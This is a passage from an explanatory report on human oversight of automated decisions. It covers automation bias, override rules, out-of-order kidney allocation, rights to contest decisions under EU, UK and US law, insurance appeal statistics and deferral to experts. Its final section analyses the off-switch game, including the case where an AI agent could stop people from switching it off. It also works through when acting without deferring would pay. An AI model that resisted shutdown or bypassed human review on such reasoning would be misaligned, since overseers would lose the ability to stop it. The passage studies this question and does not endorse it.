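Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians, so they passed on its bias even though they ignored much of its advice.

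Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. They also found that the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups, so the freedom to override allowed personal bias to affect decisions whichever model people had. The setting was artificial, with small payments and applicants described in only a few lines on a screen. In interviews, participants said they were better than an AI at judging a person's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. They also asked for more guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

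People may also scrutinise advice only when it conflicts with their prejudices, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) call *selective adherence*. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second study, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

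The two researchers later repeated the study with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused many families of childcare-benefit fraud. If so, the bias is not inevitable. But where the bias exists, telling people to override more often won't remove it, because they may still accept the advice that most needs questioning.

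### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that let governments use algorithms as long as a person supervises them. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the job these policies give them. The policies then create a false sense of security, and governments adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

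Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could use the algorithm.

Others reply that review can be made to work. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine point to drivers who took over from self-driving cars in time, and to users who easily spot a chatbot's factual errors. They want the law to require tests of human oversight. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) recommends relying on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for designing oversight, which starts by setting out the task, the risks and the outcomes. In its example, a system that scores recorded job interviews, the main risk is that the system underrates some applicants, and one outcome is how well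 the people it selects perform. An employer who measures only that outcome will miss the risk, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Green would also allow oversight supported by evidence. They differ mainly over how often such evidence will be found. On present results, Green seems right that a promise of human review should not count as a safeguard until somebody has tested it. But his argument does not show that people are better off without reviewers. Robodebt raised its false debts after the government removed the officers who had checked each case.

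### How small overrides can replace a policy

An overseer who overrides freely can create the opposite problem. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment service whose algorithm recommends which job seekers should get training. Politicians choose the algorithm to suit their goals, and case workers review each recommendation. If the case workers can override anything, the politicians have no control over which goals the service pursues.

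Even a low limit on overrides can leave case workers with a lot of influence over who gets a place. Suppose a service has 1,000 training places for 10,000 people, and case workers may override 5 percent of the 10,000 recommendations, or 500. Giving one person's place to somebody else takes two overrides, so the case workers can reassign 250 places, a quarter of the total. If they all favour young men, they are applying a second admissions policy that nobody voted for or published.

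Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that politicians choose the algorithm that would give the best result if case workers used their overrides in the worst possible way. Under this cautious rule, politicians might reject an algorithm that would work well with sensible case workers. The researchers also point out that case workers may undermine a policy by accident. For example, if politicians want training to narrow the gap between two groups but each case worker sees only one district, every decision can look reasonable while the gap stays the same.

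### Kidneys out of order

Organ transplantation in the United States shows how far unofficial exceptions can spread. About 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor. For each kidney, an algorithm ranks patients mainly by how long they have waited, but it also gives priority to children and patients who are hard to match. A regional organ procurement organisation then offers the kidney to the patients' hospitals in that order.

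It can also skip the order and offer the kidney to a hospital known for accepting organs that others refuse. That hospital may then give it to any of its patients. This was once an emergency measure. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted 328 such transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6 percent of all kidney transplants from deceased donors.

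Other counts are lower. In *AOOS Workgroup Update*, a letter from the chair of an official working group on the practice, Wilkerson (2025) says out-of-order allocation rose from about 1 percent in 2019 to about 18 percent in 2024. Part of the difference may come from how organisations record their decisions. Yu and colleagues found more than a million offers by also searching entries marked "other" for words such as "expedited" and "aggressive". *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* also concludes that irregular codes hide part of the practice.

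The organisations say they skip the order to save kidneys that would otherwise go to waste. A kidney deteriorates on ice, and working through hundreds of refusals takes hours. Allocation also became more complicated in March 2021, when a new policy began offering kidneys across much larger areas, according to *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*. Regulators had also started to judge the organisations partly by how many of their organs surgeons transplanted, a proxy that does not measure whether the right patient got the kidney.

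Yu and colleagues tested the explanation on 4,313 cases in which an organisation placed one of a donor's kidneys in the normal order and the second out of order. Because both kidneys came from the same donor, poor donor health could not explain the difference. A common definition of a hard-to-place kidney is one that the first 100 patients have not taken. In 2020, organisations typically reached patient 393 before they abandoned the order for the second kidney. By 2024 they did so at patient 28, after about ten hospitals had received an offer.

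Differences between a donor's two kidneys cannot easily explain why the organisations now give up so much sooner, because those differences existed in 2020 too. One kidney may have a cyst or a damaged artery, and 58 percent of the out-of-order kidneys were right kidneys, which many surgeons find harder to transplant because the vein is shorter.

The recipients of the two kidneys also differed.

| | Kidney given in order | Kidney given out of order |
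|---|---|---|
| Recipient's place on the list (median) | 9th | 462nd |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Years on dialysis, for the others (median) | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The people who lost out were therefore disproportionately those who had waited longest, and they were probably more often black, female or without private insurance. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because an organisation that calls the same few willing hospitals will favour those hospitals' patients. Yu and colleagues add that a hospital further up the list may never learn that a kidney was available.

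Recipients of the two kidneys survived about equally well, as did the kidneys. Transplanting out of order may still have kept some kidneys from being discarded, but the national figures show little sign of it. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) summarises research showing that the proportion of discarded kidneys rose by 6.8 percent between 2020 and 2023, while out-of-order transplants increased almost ninefold. The proportion might have risen further without those transplants.

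Dialysis Patient Citizens (2025), a patients' group, told the government that it did not want strict rules to waste kidneys, but that departures from the list should be rare and limited to real emergencies. It warned that they could otherwise lead to favouritism and side payments. It added that ordinary citizens can protest only by ceasing to sign up as donors.

### The official response

In February 2025 the Secretary of Health and Human Services ordered the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, to act on organs being allocated out of ranked order. OPTN (2025) replied with a plan to clarify and enforce its policies. It then had to define the problem, and HRSA (2025), the federal agency that supervises the network, praised its progress in June. In August, The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) reprinted a notice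 that defines the practice as allocation that both departs from the ranked list and is inconsistent with the network's policy. A new policy that allowed more exceptions would therefore reduce the official count without changing who got a kidney.

The network had already proposed such a policy, a fast route for kidneys that are hard to place. Any kidney that had spent more than six hours on ice when a hospital accepted it would qualify. In July, HRSA (2025) objected that nobody could audit the policy, because the system could not reliably show how long a kidney had been on ice when it was first offered out of order. The network's kidney committee disagreed, saying that the system calculates this time continuously and logs every offer and reply (OPTN, *Kidney committee meeting summary*, 2025).

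Wilkerson's working group began that summer, with separate teams for offers, fast placement and compliance. In December, HRSA (2025) raised another problem, which arises when a hospital accepts a kidney for one patient and then gives it to a backup. The procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to a "no", so the database shows a refusal that never happened.

The pressure on the organisations remains. On 3 November 2026, federal regulators finalised new rules under which they will keep judging the organisations by results, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). The regulators dropped a proposed definition of a "medically complex" organ because there was too little agreement on what it should cover.

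### Which rules help?

A rule that discourages bad overrides can also discourage good ones. If a case worker must write a paragraph and find a supervisor every time she disagrees with the system, but can agree by clicking a button, she has another reason to agree. An agency could reduce this problem by also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements.

The simplest rule is a list of *permitted grounds* for overriding. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment wanted something like this, and Gaudeul and colleagues suggest limiting overrides to factors that only a person can judge. The kidney network's term "hard to place" sounds precise but could cover almost anything. Even kidneys given in order had typically spent 19 hours on ice before transplant, including hours after the hospital accepted them. Clear grounds may not be enough, since the bail judges had them and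 most still did worse than the algorithm.

*Written reasons* let people check whether an exception was justified, if the reasons are true and someone reads them. Exceptions in the kidney system multiplied even though it had reason codes the whole time. Hospitals must also give a reason when they refuse a kidney. By 2024, "other" had become the most common category for refusals made before an organisation abandoned the order for a donor's second kidney. Hospitals can also depart from the list by turning down a kidney for one patient and accepting it for another lower down. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* points out that the network does not track whether they had a medical reason for doing this.

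A *second approver* might stop careless or corrupt overrides. The extra step does not always discourage justified ones. Allegheny County's staff resisted faulty scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, though this does not show that supervisors blocked bad overrides. A supervisor with fifty requests to approve could also end up clicking through them, like the software testers.

Some agencies set a *target range for the override rate*. In many American counties, staff use a points scale to decide whether to lock up a newly arrested child before the first court hearing. A common benchmark in guidance from the Juvenile Detention Alternatives Initiative, a reform programme founded by the Annie E. Casey Foundation, has been an override rate of about 15 to 20 percent. A much higher rate suggests staff have stopped using the scale, and a rate near zero may mean nobody is looking for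 exceptions.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such targets improve decisions. The bail research is a reason to doubt it, because the few judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the rest. The override rate is more useful as a warning sign. In 2020, 15 procurement organisations made exceptions for a kidney after the algorithm had successfully placed the other one from the same donor. By 2024 all 56 did, and a regulator who published each organisation's rate every quarter would have seen this early. But a fixed target could itself become a proxy, because staff who are below it near the end of the year might override a few sound recommendations to catch up.

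The best evidence on *time per case* is the drop in refusals among Anthropic's testers as requests piled up. It supports asking people to review fewer, more important decisions, but it does not establish how many minutes a decision needs. A minimum time could just make people wait before clicking. No one has shown that the bail judges would have done better with longer hearings.

*Audits* can measure how well overseers catch errors if the auditor plants some and counts how many the overseers find. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The auditor should also count how often overseers reject good recommendations, because someone who refuses everything will catch every planted error. Anthropic's experiment measured only refusals of dangerous commands.

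Planted errors work less well when people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of an employer whose hiring software follows its maker's idea of fairness. It is unclear whether the employer's overseer must adopt the same idea, and therefore whether she was biased or merely disagreed. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only practical way to prove automation bias in such a case. Audits also need honest records. If a patient's "yes" had become a "no" in the kidney database, an auditor who trusted the database would count that patient as having turned down a transplant.

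The last rule is to *review overrides regularly and revise the objective*. If case workers keep overriding a system because it ignores disabilities, the designers should add the missing information. If they override it because they think single parents deserve more help, the politicians who set the policy should decide. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides both to detect bias and to improve the system, but there seems to be no controlled study of an organisation that revised its objective this way.

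Such a review must test whether the overrides did any good before they become policy. A new kidney rule that copied what procurement organisations did in 2024 would formalise the advantage of patients who had waited less. The network could first find out how many of these exceptions save a kidney from going unused. When an organisation wants to skip the order at patient 28, a computer could choose at random whether the organisation may do so at once or must first offer the kidney to the next 50 patients. If about as many kidneys went unused either way, the organisations would have no reason to skip the order so early.

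## What can a person do against an automated decision?

A patient who misses a kidney because someone skipped the waiting list will probably never find out, so she cannot object. Uber drivers in France knew something had happened because the app stopped offering them work. In 2020 a human-rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 of them to CNIL, the French data protection regulator. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that Uber was fined €824,990,000. The Dutch regulator handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and it imposed the fine in August 2026, six years after the complaint. Uber has appealed, and any money it pays will go to the state, not the drivers.

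### What a challenge needs

Software might suspend a driver because she seems to have taken a detour to raise the fare, when in fact the police had closed a road. To get her account back, she first needs *notice* that software has made a decision about her and that she can dispute it. She also needs *reasons* specific to her case. She can't do much with a message about "suspected fraud", but if she knows the date and route of the trip, she can look for a record of the road closure.

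She also needs *grounds* on which she can win. If the company's only rule is that the software may suspend anyone whose route is 30 percent too long, a reviewer could accept that the road was closed and still uphold the suspension. The *reviewer* needs the power to lift the suspension and enough time to look at the evidence, since tired reviewers approve the software's decisions too readily. The review needs a *deadline* because the driver has rent to pay. The *remedy* should repay her lost earnings and correct her record so that the software doesn't count the same trip against her again.

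Laws differ in how much detail they give about contesting an automated decision. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people in the United States should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to checks on whole systems. They compare possible versions of the right by whether the law sets detailed rules or a broad standard that each organisation interprets, and by whether it offers only a procedure or also entitles people to a particular result.

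American law sets detailed rules for disputing credit-card billing errors. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card issuer must settle the matter within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. Until then it may not try to collect the disputed amount, so the issuer goes without the money during the dispute. A suspended driver, by contrast, goes without income while she contests the suspension, even if she eventually wins.

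Marco Almada argued in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019) that designers should plan from the start for people to challenge decisions. If the software never stored the route it expected the driver to take, for example, no reviewer can check it a month later. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Kars Alfrink and colleagues combined similar ideas from earlier research into a framework with five features of a contestable system: built-in safeguards, controls that let people influence a decision, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It also lists six practices for the organisations that build and run such systems. The framework is a useful checklist, but because it is based on existing literature, it does not show how many more people would win their cases if a company adopted it.

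### One result, or the rule behind it?

If the driver wins, she gets her account back, but the software will suspend the next driver who meets a closed road. To prevent that, someone has to change the rule, perhaps by giving the software data on road closures.

Individual appeals may never reveal that a rule is wrong. For example, a black patient who asked her hospital to check her health-cost score would probably have learned only that it was a sound forecast of her costs.

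An organisation can use individual appeals to protect a bad rule, by giving way to the few people who complain. During Robodebt, Australian officials did this by accepting defeats in tribunal cases while they kept averaging everyone else's income.

Challenging a rule usually requires data about many people, so it usually takes a union, a regulator, a court or a team of researchers. But it can't replace individual appeals, because a good rule still gives a bad result when the facts are wrong. For example, a driver whose phone reported the wrong location needs that record corrected, even if the company's rule about detours is fair.

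### Europe's limits on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it.

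An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards.

Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee merely clicks "approve". The employee must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. These requirements are the core of *meaningful human involvement*.

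Companies could also avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to lenders. One applicant who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. But a lender typically doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so the applicant could not get a full explanation from either company.

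In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court did not specify how strong the influence must be. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is less clear whether one that refuses 60 does.

The same court strengthened the right to reasons in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the credit-check company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had to explain intelligibly how it had used the customer's data to reach the result. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. People also need that explanation to spot a mistake worth challenging.

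### The fine on Uber

The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for possible fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the block could become permanent. The Dutch authority found that the decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

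Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber objected that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The company also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

The figure of 126 helps Uber less than it seems to, because it covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. Even a brief suspension can cost a driver a week's income. Uber has a better argument that the fine is disproportionate, because the authority based it on the company's 2025 turnover, not on what the drivers lost.

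The dispute about permanent deactivations is factual, and the courts will have to establish what happened. Uber's position is not entirely clear. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company says it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would imply that it once did.

It may not be necessary to decide how much human review is enough. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention", and if that is right, any real review would have been an improvement. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the Dutch authority also said that a review must be effective and able to change the outcome. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed those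 decisions, but the court found that in several cases their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The fine came very late for the drivers. Uber says it stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations over ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The complaint may have helped end both practices, but no one has yet received back pay as a result. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers get their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

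### Newer European rules

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit and public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand the output, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

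A person significantly affected by the decision has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, but these duties do not entitle her to a review. The right to an explanation is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it also applies when a person made the final decision based on the system's output.

Most of this has yet to take effect. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a May 2026 deal to change the Act's requirements and timetable. The oversight duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so it is unclear whether anyone could rely on it sooner.

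The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes much further for people who find work through apps. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) describes its two main parts as a presumption that such workers are employees and rules on management by algorithm. These rules also protect workers who really are self-employed.

Under the Directive, only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, it has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can include changing the software or abandoning it. One driver's successful complaint about a closed road could therefore force the company to fix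 the rule.

The Directive also bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining reviewers for overriding the software, which removes one reason a reviewer might uphold a decision she thinks is wrong.

About 43 million people in the EU do platform work, but they can't use most of these rights against a platform until their country has put them into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. France's labour minister had already admitted that the country would be late, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The drivers whose complaint led to the Uber fine are therefore still waiting for the stronger rules.

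Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this would turn a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if an employee could make the same decision. This would make it easier for lenders to justify automating loan decisions, since an employee could make almost any of them.

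EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, had dropped the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. For now, Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

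### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate significant decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, get a human to intervene and contest it. These safeguards apply where there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not list what a reviewer must do, but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can add more detail through regulations.

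California's privacy regulator defines human review more concretely. From 1 January 2027, its rules will cover businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Human review counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If no reviewer meets these conditions, the business must notify people beforehand, explain on request how it used the technology, and let them opt out.

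A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer. An appeal may be more useful to many people, since they have to decide whether to opt out before knowing the result. Some uses in hiring and allocating work are also exempt from the opt-out if the tool works as intended and does not discriminate unlawfully.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law will let people who receive an adverse decision correct wrong data and ask for human review, but companies have to provide that review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

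| Law | Human involvement that counts | Who may demand a review | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all relevant data | People subject to a fully automated decision under a contract or by consent | Contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent can permit automation |
| AI Act | An overseer with competence, training and authority | Nobody, but affected people may ask for an explanation | High-risk uses only; oversight duties start in December 2027 |
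| Platform Work Directive | A person decides on suspensions and closures; reviewers can override the software | People who work through platforms, employed or not | Depends on national law, which most countries have not passed |
| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers may define further | People subject to a significant automated decision | Automation generally allowed, with limits on sensitive data |
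| California | Someone who can interpret the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | People whose business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | Some hiring and work allocation |
| Colorado | Human review and reconsideration of the result | People who receive an adverse decision | Only as far as is commercially reasonable |

A company can escape most of its duties under Article 22, the British Act or California's rules by putting a competent person in charge of each decision. That is reasonable if the person really decides, but an applicant cannot see whether a reviewer spent ten minutes or two seconds on her file, and she may need a regulator to find out. The Platform Work Directive largely avoids this problem because the worker can demand an explanation and a review even if the software only supported the decision.

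### Who actually appeals?

A right to appeal helps only the people who use it. Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance. These plans often require a doctor to get approval before giving a treatment, and KFF, a health-policy research organisation, publishes yearly data on the requests.

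| Year | Requests decided | Requests denied in full or in part | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that overturned the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46.2 million | 3.4 million (7.4%) | 9.9% | 83.2% |
| 2023 | 49.8 million | 3.2 million (6.4%) | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| 2024 | 52.8 million | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 11.5% | 80.7% |

These figures do not separate denials that involved an algorithm from those that did not. They are still useful because a patient faces much the same obstacles to an appeal whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. Since 2024, federal rules have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances rather than rely on an algorithm alone.

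About four out of five appeals succeed, yet nearly nine out of ten denials are never appealed. Some patients don't appeal because the denial was right, or because their doctor can offer a different treatment. Others don't know they can; in a 2023 KFF survey of insured adults, about 60 percent did not know they had a legal right to appeal. A patient may also be too ill to handle the paperwork, or unable to wait for the answer.

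People with insurance from HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appeal even less often. KFF found that in 2023 they appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims. Insurers upheld 56 percent of the appealed denials.

Marketplace insurers don't necessarily make fewer errors than Medicare Advantage plans, even though appeals against them succeed less often. Marketplace claims are usually bills for past treatment, while the Medicare figures cover requests for approval before treatment, when a doctor who wants to go ahead has a reason to help with the appeal. In both systems the insurer hears the first appeal, so a low success rate could mean that the denials were sound or that the insurer is reluctant to admit mistakes.

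### What successful appeals reveal about the other decisions

In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that the software has an error rate of 90 percent, because more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the software to decide what it will cover.

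Even if both of the families' figures are right, they do not establish a 90 percent error rate. Patients would appeal two of every 1,000 denials and win about 1.8 of those appeals, which leaves the other 998 denials untested. Those might nearly all be right if only patients with overwhelming cases appeal, or nearly all wrong if most patients are too ill to appeal.

The same reasoning applies to the KFF figures. The share of all denials that were wrong is

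a × s + (1 − a) × u

where a is the share of denials that people appeal, s is the share of those that were wrong, and u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. For 2024, a is 0.115. If every overturned denial was a mistake and every upheld one was correct, s is 0.807. The first part of the formula then comes to 9.3 percent. But u could be anything from 0 to 1, so the error rate could be anything from 9.3 to 97.8 percent.

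Even the value of s is uncertain. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing test result, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable given the information available. An insurer may also wrongly uphold a denial on appeal.

To narrow the range, someone has to examine denials that nobody appealed. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of 250 requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. The review found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. That failure rate is serious, but far below the 80 percent that someone might infer from the appeals.

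If 13 percent of all denials were still wrong in 2024, then about 4 percent of the unappealed denials were wrong, or roughly 150,000 requests. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different years, and the reviewers used a slightly different test from the one insurers use on appeal. It suggests that people with good cases are much more likely to appeal, but that many still do not.

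A regulator could require every insurer to pay for an independent review of a random sample of unappealed denials each year. This would give the regulator an estimate of the error rate that did not depend on who had complained. If the reviewers kept finding the same mistake, the insurer could search its records for other patients affected and reopen their cases, so that even patients who didn't know they could appeal might get their treatment.

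## Can a system be designed to accept human correction?

Overrides and appeals happen only when a person notices that something is wrong. Designers can also build a system that picks out the cases it is likely to get wrong and passes them to a person, which is called *deferral*. On some social media platforms, for example, software catches the posts that obviously break the rules, and human moderators examine the rest.

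### When should a system ask?

A simple rule is to ask a person whenever the system's confidence falls below a fixed level. But this ignores whether the person would do any better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, compare the two directly. In their analysis, the system should defer when

person's expected error + cost of asking < system's expected error

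Suppose software reads chest X-rays. On one kind of scan it is wrong 10 percent of the time, while a radiologist is wrong 6 percent of the time. The hospital decides to count a radiologist's time on 100 scans as equal to two errors. Deferring to the radiologist on 100 scans then counts as 8 errors, compared with 10 for the software alone, so the software should defer. If the radiologist were wrong 9 percent of the time, deferring would count as 11 errors, and the software should decide alone even though the radiologist is slightly more accurate.

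The software therefore needs an estimate of how often this radiologist errs on each kind of scan. It can learn this from past cases that record both her decision and the right answer. But she may know things that are missing from the software's data, such as how ill the patient looks, and the software has to predict when that knowledge will help without having access to it. Collecting her decisions also takes up her time, so *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes a way to learn where a person errs from as few examples as possible.

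Mozannar and Sontag also show why designers should train the software with the person's strengths in mind. In an invented example, a hospital has 60 common scans and 40 unusual ones. Its radiologist makes no mistakes on the common scans but gets 30 percent of the unusual ones wrong. The hospital can choose between two versions of the software.

| | Errors on 60 common scans | Errors on 40 unusual scans | Total if the software works alone | Total if the radiologist reads the common scans |
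|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Version B | 18 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

A developer who tested the software alone would choose version A, but version B is far better for this hospital because it is good at what the radiologist finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag get this result by training the part that makes predictions together with the part that decides when to defer. They tested the method on tasks such as detecting hate speech and reading chest X-rays, but the X-ray experts were simulations whose skill did not change. A real radiologist may become less careful as the software sends her more scans, as Anthropic's testers did when permission requests piled up. Her past error rate would then be lower than her current one.

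### What if both errors are measured on the wrong target?

The rule also needs a "right answer" against which to score the person and the system. Suppose a hospital uses health costs to measure need. A doctor refers a very ill woman whose costs are low because she rarely manages to get to appointments. By the hospital's records, the software was right to give the woman a low score and the doctor was wrong to refer her. As the doctor refers more patients like this, the doctor's recorded error rate rises and the software defers to the doctor less often. Deferral then takes decisions away from the people who could correct the measure of need.

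*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) offers a partial remedy by estimating which cases experts would consistently decide the same way. The software can then learn from the experts' decisions in those cases and from recorded outcomes in the rest, or it can make no recommendation where the experts agree. This would help the ill woman if most doctors would refer her. But doctors may also agree because they share a prejudice, and the method would then treat that prejudice as knowledge.

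### The off-switch game

An AI agent with access to a computer system might be able to stop people from turning it off, which software that classifies X-rays cannot do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

The off-switch game has one machine and one person. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act immediately without consulting her, tell her its plan and let her decide, or switch itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the uncertainty as if chance sets the value of the action before the game begins and reveals it only to the person.

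In an invented example, an agent that manages a company's files considers deleting a large folder. Deleting it is worth +10 if nobody needs the folder (probability 0.6) and −12 if somebody does (probability 0.4). Leaving the folder alone is worth 0.

If the agent deletes the folder without asking, the average value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−12) = 1.2

If it asks a person who knows whether the folder matters, she approves the deletion in the good case and stops it in the bad one. The average is then

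0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is better by 4.8, which is the expected harm the person prevents. An agent that maximises value for her should therefore leave her able to stop it. It also has no reason to switch itself off, because that would be worth 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for any probabilities and values, an agent never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses what is best for her, and that it gains whenever its planned action might be either good or bad. Her decision gives the agent useful information, because she stops it only when stopping is better.

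Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the folder matters or not. Deferring then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−12) = 6 − 10.8e

Deferring is better than acting alone as long as its value, 6 − 10.8e, is greater than 1.2, so the person can be wrong up to about 44 percent of the time. At 50 percent she is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth 0.6, halfway between leaving the folder alone (0) and deleting it (1.2). The agent would then do better to delete it. Likewise, the agent would have no reason to protect a switch that lightning might trip at random.

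### Why certainty removes the reason to defer

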